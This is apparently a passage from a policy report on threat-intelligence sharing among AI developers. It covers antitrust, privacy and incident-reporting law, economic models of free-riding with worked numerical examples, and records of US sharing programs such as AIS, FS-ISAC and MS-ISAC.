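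*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed in Congress by Latta (2026), would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information in good faith about serious AI security risks. These risks include help with biological and cyber weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and distillation that benefits a hostile country. The amendment would therefore cover findings about dangerous capabilities, which the 2015 Act probably doesn't. It would not cover romance scams and probably would not cover most influence campaigns.

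Beyond allowing information exchange, the amendment would let competitors agree to delay or limit the release of a model, provided they first notified the Justice Department and the FTC. The 2015 Act explicitly doesn't permit exchanges of customer lists or future competitive plans. Latta's text keeps a similar warning about prices but omits customer lists and competitive plans, presumably because an agreement to delay a model is a competitive plan.

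The protection would be weaker than it first appears because a company would have to prove in court that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for the permitted purpose. The exemption would therefore help it win a lawsuit but might not prevent one. The recipient would also need internal controls to stop its staff from using the information for other purposes.

The argument that antitrust fears are overstated rests on the 2014 statement and on what the companies already do. A competitor learns nothing about prices from a list of malicious domains. The Forum's members signed their agreement three months after the agencies withdrew the general guidelines, and they have since exchanged jailbreaks and intelligence on distillation. Antitrust risk is also a convenient excuse for a company that would prefer not to spend its investigators' time on a rival's problem.

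The second view is more convincing for warnings about threat actors. Antitrust problems are much more likely when companies agree on how to respond to a warning than when they only share facts. If Company A describes what it saw and Company B investigates and makes its own decision, they have not agreed to exclude anyone. Antitrust concerns are more reasonable for warnings about distillation, where the target is a competitor, and most reasonable for joint decisions to hold back a model.

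### Limits on disclosing what users write

An AI company's warnings concern its own customers, and US law protects the contents of their conversations more strongly than the records around them.

The main federal statute, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, restricts companies that provide communication or storage services to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' messages. Exceptions allow disclosure to protect the company's own rights or property, or to alert the government to an emergency that could kill or seriously injure someone. A company may give other customer records, such as names and connection times, to another company, but it usually needs a legal order, an emergency or another exception before giving them to the government.

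Where the 2015 Act's protections don't apply, OpenAI could more easily tell Anthropic which email address a propagandist used than tell the FBI. The 1986 statute may not cover chatbots, because a chatbot answers the user and doesn't carry a message to another person, but a careful company would probably assume that the statute applies.

The 2015 Act overrides the older statute for information that qualifies as an indicator. Company A could therefore send the engineer's malware to Company B, even though the engineer had typed it into a private conversation. Company A would not have that assurance for prompts asking for political tweets. A warning about such prompts should probably contain account details and a general description of the method, which together are often enough to start an investigation.

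The 2015 Act does not override European law. Morrison Foerster advises international companies to check foreign privacy rules regardless of what US law permits. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for sharing personal data. Companies can often rely on their "legitimate interests", and the regulation's preamble gives preventing fraud and protecting networks as examples. They must still weigh those interests against the rights of the people whose data they share, and share only the data needed for their purpose.

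The GDPR sets stricter conditions for data that reveals political opinions. An influence campaign's prompts may reveal such opinions if they reflect the user's own views. The GDPR also restricts data about criminal offenses, which could include a warning that a named person is writing malware.

A company that receives someone's data from another company must normally tell that person, unless doing so would seriously undermine the purpose of using the data. Telling a suspected hacker about an investigation would clearly undermine it, but the exception is harder to defend after the company has closed the case. Hashing an email address, as Company A might do, reduces the risk, but the law still applies because the hash identifies a person if Company B can match it to a customer.

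European law makes each case of sharing more work but does not forbid it. A bank can automate the exchange of malicious domains because most of them raise few privacy questions, but an AI company that wants to share what a European user wrote may need a lawyer to review it first.

### The FTC's subpoenas

In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency had asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

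The 2015 Act does little to help the companies here. Its limits on regulatory use cover indicators that a company gives the government under the Act, but not the company's own investigation files, even if a shared indicator came from one. Suppose Anthropic gives CISA an attacker's address and keeps an internal memo on how Claude helped the attacker for three weeks before anyone noticed. The FTC could ask for the memo, even though it could not build a case on the address.

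This gives lawyers a reason to want fewer memos, or to have outside counsel run investigations so that the findings stay confidential. Either would make sharing worse, because investigators can't warn another company about a pattern that nobody wrote down, and a warning that must pass through outside counsel will arrive late. A company might also fear that a private message to a competitor, such as an admission that a safeguard had failed, would reach the FTC.

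There is little evidence yet that the companies have become warier. The investigation began in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic published its frankest misuse report that September, admitting that Claude had helped Chinese security offices monitor dissidents. But the company may have chosen those cases before it knew how far the investigation would go, and published reports don't show whether staff have stopped recording some things internally. A better test will be whether the 2027 reports contain fewer such admissions.

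Keeping poor records is also risky. Destroying documents after receiving a subpoena can be a crime, and a company that can't show how it handled an incident may look negligent. The largest AI developers now have legal duties to report some incidents, which is hard to do without records.

### Duties to report to government

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the EU's AI Act require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to a public authority. The table compares these duties with voluntary sharing under the 2015 Act. The EU's reporting deadlines come from a code of practice that most large US developers have signed, though Meta declined to.

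| | 2015 Act | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is reporting compulsory? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What it covers | Threats to computer systems and weaknesses in them | "Critical safety incidents", such as a catastrophic risk that causes actual harm | "Serious incidents", such as deaths or major disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Deadline | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm |
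| Who receives the report | Other companies, government agencies or both | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a public safety authority if danger is imminent | The European Commission's AI Office and sometimes national authorities |

Most misuse would not trigger either duty. The plant engineer's malware had not harmed anyone when Company A closed the account, so Company A would probably not have to report it in California or the EU. The same is true of the Kenyan tweets and the chikungunya grant application. The extortion campaign against 17 organizations is more likely to trigger the EU duty, because its victims included healthcare providers and the EU definition covers harm that an AI system causes indirectly.

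SB 53 covers one kind of information that is hard to get through voluntary channels. Large developers must regularly send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. These summaries could describe a dangerous capability in an unreleased model. But California may not publish them in full, and no rule requires developers to warn their competitors.

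US cybersecurity law has a similar division. A 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, provides for certain companies to report cyberattacks and ransom payments to the government. The Congressional Research Service describes this as occasional, one-way reporting meant to help the government learn from past events, whereas the 2015 Act supports continual sharing in every direction and may prevent attacks. SB 53 and the EU AI Act are much closer to the 2022 law. Reports made under them can alert a government to a serious incident, but they are a slow and uncertain way for OpenAI to learn that someone banned by Anthropic has just opened an account.

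Congress could go further and make threat sharing itself compulsory. The Congressional Research Service raises the option of requiring it of companies that gather large amounts of threat information, such as cloud providers and cybersecurity firms. Those companies could then no longer contribute nothing, but they could still meet the requirement by sharing thousands of outdated internet addresses while keeping their best intelligence to themselves.

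## Economic models of sharing and free-riding

Congress would have less need to compel sharing if companies already gained enough from it. Economists have studied whether companies gain enough to share voluntarily since the early 2000s, when the first ISACs were recruiting members. They usually conclude that a group of firms does better when everyone shares, but that each firm does better still when the others share and it doesn't.

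*Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024), a review of the wider field, counts 12 studies of threat-intelligence sharing. The earliest model only two firms. Later ones model many firms and a trusted third party that pools their reports, much like an ISAC, or let each firm choose its partners. *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing* (Laube and Böhme, 2017), a survey of such work, concluded that many models assume sharing is beneficial and that empirical support is often missing. The models can therefore explain why a firm might withhold useful information, but they can't establish that the information is useful.

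### Sharing can replace spending

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two firms that each want to protect a set of information, such as customer records. Each firm decides how much to spend on security. Spending makes a break-in less likely, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. If the other firm shares what it has learned, some of its spending protects the first firm too. Firm 1 chooses its spending to minimize its total expected cost:

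P(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L + x₁

Here x₁ and x₂ are what firms 1 and 2 spend, and θ₂ is the fraction of its information that firm 2 shares, from 0 to 1. P is the probability of a break-in at firm 1, and L is what a break-in would cost that firm.

In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge replaces a dollar of a firm's own spending. Suppose two firms would each spend $10 million alone, and each shares half of what it learns. Both cut their spending to $6.67 million, because the other firm's information is worth $3.33 million to them. Each firm is as secure as before and spends a third less.

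In the general model, sharing can raise security, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how well the partner's information replaces a firm's own work. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the probability of a break-in rises from 0.185% to 0.194% because the firm cuts its own security spending. The firm is still better off, since it saves more than it expects to lose. A government that promotes sharing to protect the public may value that result less than the firm does.

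Firms in this model free-ride in two ways. They spend too little, because each ignores how its spending benefits the other, and they have a reason to withhold information. Suppose firm 1 stops sharing while firm 2 still shares half of what it learns. Firm 2 no longer gets any help, so it goes back to spending $10 million. Firm 1 receives half of the resulting knowledge and now needs to spend only $5 million. Withholding saves firm 1 another $1.67 million without making it less secure.

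Firm 2 can reason the same way. Gordon and colleagues conclude that if firms choose how much to share, the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything. Strictly, their model also allows a stable outcome in which only one firm shares, because a firm whose partner shares nothing neither gains nor loses by sharing. Even a tiny cost of sharing would rule out this second outcome.

This happens even though the model assumes that sharing is free and that the firms aren't rivals, so neither profits when the other suffers a break-in. Removing rivalry between AI companies would therefore not be enough to remove free-riding.

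The paper's remedy is to charge each member for the other members' actual losses, minus a fixed subsidy equal to the losses they would expect if everyone behaved ideally. A firm would then care about its partner's losses as much as its own. But the center would have to verify every loss and know how each member's spending affected its risk, which is far more than any bank would want to disclose. According to *Duopoly insurers' incentives for data quality under a mandatory cyber data sharing* (2023), researchers using later models have typically reached similar results and then studied which incentives would produce cooperation.

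### When competition encourages sharing

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reaches a more hopeful result by including customers in its model. Two firms that sell similar products first decide how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set their prices.

Four things affect demand for a firm's product in this model. The firm's own security investment attracts customers, and its competitor's investment draws some away. Customers feel safer if the competitor shares information with the firm, but they are put off if information the firm has shared leaks out.

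A firm gains indirectly from sharing information with a competitor. The information makes the competitor's product more attractive, so the competitor can charge more, which lets the firm raise its own price too. Firms whose products are close substitutes gain more from avoiding a price war, so the model predicts that they will share more. It also predicts more sharing by larger firms, because they earn more from any increase in demand.

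Sharing and investment are also strategic complements, meaning that when one firm does more of either, the other responds by doing more of both. In Gordon and colleagues' model, by contrast, one firm's effort lets the other do less.

Customers pay for part of this cooperation through higher prices, though Gal-Or and Ghose find that society as a whole still gains. The firms share less than would be best for society. An ISAC that coordinated their sharing and investment to maximize joint profits would bring them closer to that level, as long as it didn't also help them fix prices.

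The result depends on customers valuing the cooperation. If they don't, neither firm shares anything. This is a problem for private channels between AI companies, because a business choosing between Claude and ChatGPT can't reward either developer for warnings the business never hears about. The model fits public misuse reports better, since customers can read them.

The incentive to share also weakens if the information lowers a competitor's cost per unit, because the competitor can then cut its price. This probably applies to AI developers to some degree. They run safeguards on huge numbers of conversations, so a tip that helps a competitor build a cheaper detector lowers that competitor's cost of serving each customer.

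Competition can have the opposite effect in models of other kinds of data. In *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023) study companies that share data for training predictive models, and find that companies share more when competition is weaker. In their model, shared data makes competitors more efficient, and there are no customers whom sharing might reassure. The effect of competition therefore depends on whom the shared information helps. A joint announcement about catching hackers may help every developer's reputation, while a detailed account of a model's weaknesses may mostly help competitors.

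### Six firms with one report each

A made-up example shows how the incentives work in a larger group. Suppose six identical firms each have one report per round. Sharing a report costs the firm 2 in investigators' time and lawyers' review, and the report is worth 1 to each of the other five.

| What happens in the round | Firm A receives | Firm A pays | Firm A's net gain | Net gain of each other firm |
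|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six share | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Only A withholds | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Nobody shares | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If A withholds, it saves 2 and the others lose 5 in total. Every firm faces the same choice, so in a single round none of them shares and all six end up with nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players. *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) models firms in an ISAC this way.

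Firms in an ISAC, however, interact repeatedly. How much this helps depends on the discount factor, δ, which measures how much a firm values future gains. A firm with a δ of 0.9 values a gain of 1 in the next round at 0.9 today.

Suppose the firms agree that one withheld report will end all sharing for good. A firm that keeps sharing gets 3 in every round, worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A firm that withholds gets 5 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good if

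3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, which means δ ≥ 0.4.

In general, the threshold is c/B, where c is the cost of sharing and B is what a firm receives when all the others share. Here the threshold is 2/5.

Now suppose the other firms notice withholding only a quarter of the time. A firm that always withholds gets 5 in the first round and has a three-quarters chance of getting away with it and doing the same in the next. If V is the total value of withholding, then V = 5 + 0.75δV, so V = 5/(1 − 0.75δ). Sharing is at least as good if

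3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5/(1 − 0.75δ), which means 2.75δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 0.73.

With q as the chance of noticing, the general threshold is c/(c + q(B − c)).

The required discount factor of 0.73 is harder to meet when firms have something to share less often. Suppose a company values a gain one year away at 90% of a gain today. If it has a report every year, it will share even if the others notice only about 7% of withheld reports. If it has one every three years, its discount factor per round is 0.9³, or 0.729, which is barely enough. At one report every four years, it will withhold. Routine exchanges of indicators are therefore easier to sustain than exchanges of rare, serious findings, which the Frontier Model Forum prioritizes.

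The discount factor also reflects the chance that there will be no next round. A member that sees a 30% chance of the agreement collapsing before its next report has a discount factor of at most 0.7, however patient it is.

### Mistaken suspicion

The rule that one withheld report ends all sharing works badly if firms can misjudge each other. A firm that found nothing this month looks much like one that hid what it found. If each of the six honest firms has a 5% chance of wrongly seeming to withhold in any round, the chance that at least one does is 26%, and sharing would last less than four rounds on average.

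Naghizadeh and Liu use a gentler punishment. In their two-firm example, if one firm looks more suspicious, some of its future gains go to the other, and sharing continues. If both look equally suspicious, the split does not need to change.

The paper considers two sources of suspicion. One is an outside monitor, such as a government or a research group, that publishes a rating of how fully each firm has reported. The other is the firms themselves, which tell each other whom they suspect. Under the paper's proposed rules, a firm's accusations never affect its own payoff, so it has no reason to lie. Relying on firms' accusations requires at least three firms, because someone other than the accuser and the accused has to be involved.

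The monitor can be quite inaccurate, because the proof requires only that withholding and honest reporting raise suspicion at different rates, although the paper assumes that the monitor catches withholding more than half the time. With either source of suspicion, firms that care enough about the future can sustain almost complete sharing.

However, the proof relies on folk theorems, which show that patient players who keep meeting can sustain almost any outcome that leaves each of them better off than no cooperation would, including many outcomes with much less sharing. The result therefore shows that selfish firms can cooperate fully, but not that they are likely to. Naghizadeh and Liu also do not say how much patience firms need for a given quality of monitoring. The figure of 0.73 applies only to one simple rule without false alarms.

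### Larger groups and overlapping reports

When members divide a fixed benefit, free-riding gets worse as the group grows. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) gives the example of a six-person team in which one member could work five extra hours to save the team 12 hours. That member's share of the saving is only two hours, so the extra work isn't worth it to them, and their share would be smaller in a larger team.

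One bank can use a threat report without leaving less for the others, so firms don't divide it in this way. Adding members to the six-firm example gives everyone more reports. If withholding is always noticed, the threshold falls from 0.67 with four firms to 0.4 with six and 0.2 with 11.

Keeping track of 7,000 members is harder than keeping track of six, but detection would have to get much worse to cancel the benefit of a larger group. With 11 firms, the threshold stays below 0.73 as long as the others notice about one withheld report in ten.

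Overlap between reports is a more serious problem. If the firms face the same attackers, the fifth report may add little to the first four. Suppose the first report is worth 1 and each extra report is worth half as much as the one before. Five reports are worth 1.94 in total, which is less than the cost of sharing one. The firms wouldn't share however patient they were, and new members wouldn't help, since the total can never exceed 2. With milder overlap, Naghizadeh and Liu show that it can be best for only some firms to report, so a member that sends nothing isn't necessarily doing harm.

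The Frontier Model Forum is small, with six members. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted leaders in industry, government and civil society, who ranked information and incident sharing as the second most important way to improve AI security. They also point out that AI development is concentrated in a few private labs. That should make it easier for the labs to watch each other, but it also means that each has few others to learn from.

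### Unequal firms and rivals

Suppose one of the six firms is a large developer with its own investigators. It already knows most of what the others could tell it, so it values their five reports at only 0.3 each, or 1.5 in total. Its own report still costs 2 to share but is worth 3 to each of the five small firms.

The large firm would lose 0.5 in every round of full sharing, so it won't share however patient it is. The pool then loses a report worth 15 that the firm could have shared by spending 2. The small firms also become less reliable partners to each other, because their threshold rises from 0.29 to 0.5 when the large firm leaves.

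Payment could fix this. If each small firm paid 0.5 on receiving the large firm's report, the large firm would make a profit and the small ones would still gain 2.5 each. But a company might be uneasy about selling information about its customers to competitors, and the buyers would have to judge what a report was worth before reading it.

Firms can also share only part of their data. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, a company with far more data than its competitor shares almost none of it, while the smaller company shares everything. When the two have similar amounts, the larger one shares nearly all of its data. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) proves that if firms may share different amounts, there is always an arrangement that benefits every firm. It also proposes a contract that gives all firms equal gains, so none has a reason to lie about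 how much data it has. In its experiments, though, the gains were substantial mainly among firms that started out fairly similar.

In the next case, the six firms are equal again, but each report also helps its recipients win customers from the sender, as a description of a failed safeguard might. The sender loses 2.5 in business, 0.5 to each competitor. If everyone shares, each firm wins back the 2.5 it loses and still gains 3 per round. But a firm that withholds now gets 7.5, because it wins customers and loses none. The threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.6, or from 0.73 to 0.86 if the others notice only a quarter of withheld reports.

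The Forum's limits on how members may use shared information can reduce this problem. If a recipient obeys the ban on using a warning to win business, the sender's loss is closer to 2 than to 4.5.

A threat to all six firms has the opposite effect. Suppose the report describes a distillation campaign, and the sender gains 0.5 from each competitor that blocks it, because the company behind the campaign ends up with a weaker product. If all five competitors block it, the sender gains 2.5, more than the report costs, so it will share even in a single round and even if no other firm ever does.

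### Pools that only contributors can use

A published misuse report is a public good, because anyone can read it and nobody can keep a particular reader out. A members-only pool is a club good, because many members can use it at once but the club can exclude everyone else.

Excluding outsiders doesn't stop members from free-riding on each other, so a club may need a contribution rule, under which members must supply information to keep receiving it. If the six firms gave reports only to those that had shared in the same round, a firm that withheld would get nothing instead of 5. Sharing would then be the better choice even for a firm that ignored future rounds.

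Sharing is hard to start. A firm that shares with two others receives 2 and loses 2, so it needs at least three other contributors to benefit. If it expects fewer, it stays out, and so do the other firms.

*Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 2026) proposes a more gradual rule for organizations, such as hospitals, that can't easily sell their data. Each pair of members exchanges equal amounts, up to what the smaller contributor has. If one hospital has collected 10 samples and another has 4, each gives the other 4. If the second hospital collects one more, it receives an additional sample from the first and from every other member that has at least 5.

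This rule involves no payments. One of its stable outcomes is at least as good for every member as any other stable outcome, and no other pattern of collecting could make one member better off without making another worse off. With suitable enforcement, members also have no reason to lie about their costs or how much they value the data.

A quota works for the samples because they are interchangeable. Threat reports aren't, so members could fill a quota with outdated material, as they could under a legal duty to share. Somebody would have to judge quality, and members might disagree about whether a jailbreak is worth more than a list of accounts.

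Excluding firms that don't contribute is also wasteful, since giving a report to one more firm costs almost nothing. A small developer with few users may have no intelligence to contribute, but a user banned elsewhere may go there next. A strict contribution rule would then keep the warning from the company that most needed it.

### Predictions that records could test

Several of these results could be wrong in practice. The table lists the main ones and the evidence that would count against them.

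| Prediction | Model | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms spend less on their own security when they receive others' information | Gordon and colleagues | Similar firms spend more after gaining access to a pool |
| Firms that sell closer substitutes share more | Gal-Or and Ghose | Direct competitors share less than firms in neighboring markets |
| A much larger firm shares little with a small one | Tsoy and Konstantinov | The largest members share the greatest part of what they find |
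| Better monitoring can support more sharing | Naghizadeh and Liu | Ratings of members' reporting change nothing |
| Tying access to contribution increases what members supply | Hakim and colleagues | Members leave or send worthless material |

Simple comparisons of security spending or report counts could mislead. Firms may join an ISAC just after a bad attack, when they are also raising their security budgets, so a rise in spending wouldn't disprove the prediction that shared information reduces the need for it. Large banks face more attacks than small ones and would send more reports even if they withheld most of what they knew. A fair test would compare what each firm shares with what it finds, but only the firm knows what it finds.

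*A Coupling Approach to Analyzing Games with Dynamic Environments* (2022) includes a model in which firms get better at sharing and using intelligence as they practice. So if members of a new sharing pool contribute more each year, they may be responding to its rules or learning how to write useful reports.

Outsiders can't yet run most of these tests on AI developers because the Forum discloses so little about its members' exchanges, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) also notes. An outside monitor of the kind Naghizadeh and Liu describe would have the same difficulty.

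### Assumptions that fit AI developers poorly

The most important mismatch is that Gordon and colleagues' economic model assumes the firm that decides how much to spend on security also bears the loss from a break-in. With most misuse of AI models, the loss falls on the victim rather than the AI company.

In one of the paper's formulas, a firm that receives no outside information spends √L − 1 on security, where L is its loss from a break-in. If a break-in causes harm of 100 and the firm bears all of it, the firm spends 9 and the chance of harm is one in ten. If the firm bears only 4 of the 100, it spends 1 and the chance rises to one in two. Spending less also leaves the firm with less knowledge to share, however good the sharing agreement is.

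*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a related problem, in which an AI developer's customers build products on its system. The customers pay for accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice, and the developer may invest too little in safety because it receives only part of the benefit. A minimum safety standard increases investment, though a strict one can drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks. Misuse probably weakens the incentive further, because a travel agency will pay for a safer chatbot but a gang that buys access to run romance scams will not.

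The models also leave out where attackers go after a developer bans them. A banned attacker may move to a competitor, which makes a warning more valuable to that competitor but not to the developer that could send it.

Withheld intelligence is probably harder to notice among AI developers than among banks. A break-in at a bank may become public when customers complain or stolen records appear for sale, and other banks can then ask why they weren't told. An AI company can close an account without leaving a public trace. Another developer might learn of the ban only if the banned user joined its own service and mentioned it.

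Finally, the models treat the cost of sharing as fixed and the firms as entirely selfish. Investigators may warn a competitor because they want a scam to stop, particularly if the warning takes ten minutes to write, but legal doubts can make it take weeks. In the six-firm example with a one-in-four chance of noticing, doubling that chance would lower the threshold from 0.73 to 0.57. Halving the cost of sharing instead would lower it to 0.5, so a standard form and legal approval in advance might encourage cooperation more than closer monitoring.

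## Who joins and who contributes: records and surveys of ISACs

The best public record of who contributes to a shared pool comes from Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free US government service that CISA created in 2016. The record exists because the 2015 Act required inspectors general to report on federal threat sharing every two years. Participants connect their computers to AIS to receive indicators from others, and may send in their own. AIS isn't an ISAC, since it serves every sector, and some ISACs take part in it. But like a bank in FS-ISAC, each participant can contribute or only read.

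### The federal program's rise and fall

The figures below come mainly from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department. The last column includes defensive measures, such as firewall rules.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
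|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 0.2 |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 |

Between 2020 and 2022, participants in CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) service fell from 304 to 135, and the number of indicators shared fell by 93%. In a 2024 audit, the inspector general attributed the loss of participants partly to CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. CISA stopped promoting AIS in May 2022 and gave no reason. One major stakeholder learned of the service only through its own research. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* adds that CISA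 planned an online marketplace to advertise AIS but never launched it, and that the auditors repeatedly tried and failed to interview senior managers about this.

The halt in promotion explains little of the decline. The count for 2021 was already down to 150, so about nine-tenths of the drop came before the halt. AIS had also grown quickly in 2017 and 2018, when CISA had no dedicated staff for it and the program manager's time on it fell from a half to a fifth. Poor outreach may explain why few newcomers joined, but not why half the participants left in one year. Some of those who left may have kept receiving the data, because ISACs, commercial security products and shared government services also pass on AIS indicators.

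The number of indicators fell because one federal agency, which the audit didn't name, stopped sharing them in 2022. It had been supplying about 9 million a year, and it cited unspecified security concerns about moving information from its own system into AIS. The collection that federal agencies share shrank from 9,484,158 indicators in 2021 to 413,834 in 2022.

The 2024 recovery also depended on a single contributor. A private cybersecurity platform joined that March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. Each share is about 4.4 million indicators, so the platform presumably sent the same ones to both collections, and the total of 10.3 million counts them twice. Without the platform, the public collection would have held about 545,000 indicators, only slightly more than the previous year's 514,000.

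Only two of the 188 participants submitted indicators in 2017, and nine of 252 did in 2018, according to DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020). If CISA had cut off every participant that submitted nothing in 2018, it would have lost 243 of them.

Some of the 243 may have been unable to contribute rather than unwilling. Participants told the auditors about incompatible file formats, and some wanted training in how to send information back. CISA officials later gave other reasons why federal agencies didn't contribute. Some agencies didn't want to spend resources preparing their internal findings for outsiders, which is free-riding in the economists' sense. Others said they weren't advanced enough to produce anything unique. They may have had nothing to share, though an agency that wanted to avoid the work could say the same.

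This record supports the economic models' general prediction that organizations will take what others share and give little back. It fits less well with the models' suggestion that a large firm will share little with small ones, since two very large contributors supplied most of the indicators in AIS. But nobody outside those two organizations knows how much they withheld, so the record can't show whether that suggestion is wrong. The private platform also passes on data from its customers, so one entry on the list of participants may represent hundreds of organizations.

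### Barriers that agencies and industry report

*Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) covers ways besides AIS that US agencies and infrastructure operators exchange warnings. For the report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, interviewed 14 federal agencies and seven other bodies: two ISACs, four councils of infrastructure operators, and a council of state and local governments. GAO asked open-ended questions and reported the six barriers to sharing that at least a third of the 21 organizations raised.

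| Barrier | Federal agencies that raised it (of 14) | Other bodies that raised it (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Too little money or staff | 8 | 5 |
| Secret or sensitive material that agencies can't pass on widely | 9 | 4 |
| Warnings that arrive late | 7 | 3 |
| Operators volunteering too little | 9 | 0 |
| Warnings that recipients can't act on | 5 | 4 |
| Weak ties between agencies and operators | 6 | 2 |

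The fourth row shows that nine agencies complained that operators don't volunteer enough, while none of the seven other bodies did. Those bodies were more likely to complain about what the government sends them. One council said the FBI's March 2022 warning about attacks on election officials came five months after the attacks. The zero in the fourth row doesn't mean that the seven bodies think operators share enough, because GAO didn't ask them directly. But it suggests that asking people about free-riding is a poor way to measure it, since few will mention their own.

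Companies also withhold information for reasons other than cost. GAO cites earlier findings by several inspectors general that some firms expect trouble with regulators or customers if they cooperate with law enforcement, and that firms don't understand how agencies use and protect what they send. Of the 21 organizations, 20 said that strong relationships made sharing easier. The Treasury, for example, credited its ties with the financial sector's ISAC and coordinating council. It also said that it struggled to build close relationships with every firm in the sector, so this trust may not extend far beyond the firms that already take part.

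These problems go back to at least 2004, when GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* reported ISAC representatives' concerns about raising the share of each sector that joins, building trust and securing funding. In 2010, only 27% of the 56 industry representatives GAO surveyed said the government was giving them timely and usable warnings to a great or moderate extent, according to Route Fifty's *Government, industry fall short in sharing cyber threat data* (2010). GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) concludes that the 2015 Act has helped, but describes several of the barriers as long-standing.

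Operators complain that they get little back, which could explain why they contribute little. A company that receives outdated warnings has less reason to spend an analyst's time writing its own. However, these surveys can't show whether this happens, because they didn't compare what each respondent received with what it sent.

### Why auditors hear mostly from satisfied users

For its 2025 audit, the inspector general asked 135 AIS participants what they thought of the service. Ten replied, none of them federal. Those the auditors interviewed called AIS useful and effective.

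This contrasts sharply with the audit of 2017 and 2018, in which 11 of 17 participants said the indicators lacked the context they needed and only five called the program effective or helpful. AIS may have improved in between, since CISA had added ways to filter indicators and score their reliability. But the later respondents were also a small, self-selected group. They had stayed while some 200 others left, and they had chosen to answer. The group therefore excluded organizations that had given up on AIS in 2021, and probably also those that had stopped looking at the feed.

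Even the program's own counts can be unreliable. CISA reported increasing the number of indicators by 162% between 2019 and 2020, but DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) notes that nobody could validate that increase. The table's 2020 figure of 12 million indicators is therefore only what CISA reported.

### Two centers with different funding

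Banks and other members fund FS-ISAC themselves. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which serves state, local, tribal and territorial governments, was free to its members for about two decades because the federal government paid for it.

| | FS-ISAC | MS-ISAC |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 7,000 organizations in 2018 | 18,574 in September 2025 and 5,618 in June 2026 |
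| Typical members | Banks, insurers and other regulated financial firms | Cities, counties, school districts, public hospitals and police departments |
| Main funding | Members' dues | Federal money until September 2025, then fees and support from its parent organization |
| Basis for fees | Exposure to cyber risk | Annual operating budget |
| How members contribute | Voluntary reports | Sensors on their networks, and voluntary reports |
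| Share of members that contribute | Unknown | Unknown |

The last row matters most for free-riding. It can't be filled in from either center's membership figure, because a bank that reports every week and a bank that never logs in each count as one member.

FS-ISAC grew to thousands of members after basic membership became free and the Treasury paid for new technology. MS-ISAC has replaced free membership with fees and has lost most of its members.

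### What happened when MS-ISAC began to charge

MS-ISAC started receiving federal money in 2005. In March 2025, the government announced a $10 million cut to the center's funding, and the center ran on emergency money until the end of September, according to Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025). The Center for Internet Security, the non-profit that runs MS-ISAC, was spending about $1 million a month to keep it going. The government said it made the cut because MS-ISAC duplicated other federal programs and federal priorities had changed.

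MS-ISAC now charges membership fees based on an organization's annual operating budget, and a state can buy a membership that covers every public body within it, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC® Membership FAQ*. StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026) reports that 11 states had bought one by early February 2026.

By mid-June, MS-ISAC had 21 states, two territories and about 2,700 local bodies that paid for their own membership or received subsidies, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding*. Another 2,895 organizations belonged through statewide memberships bought by 15 states. The total of 5,618 was 70% lower than on the day federal funding ended, when all 56 states and territories were members.

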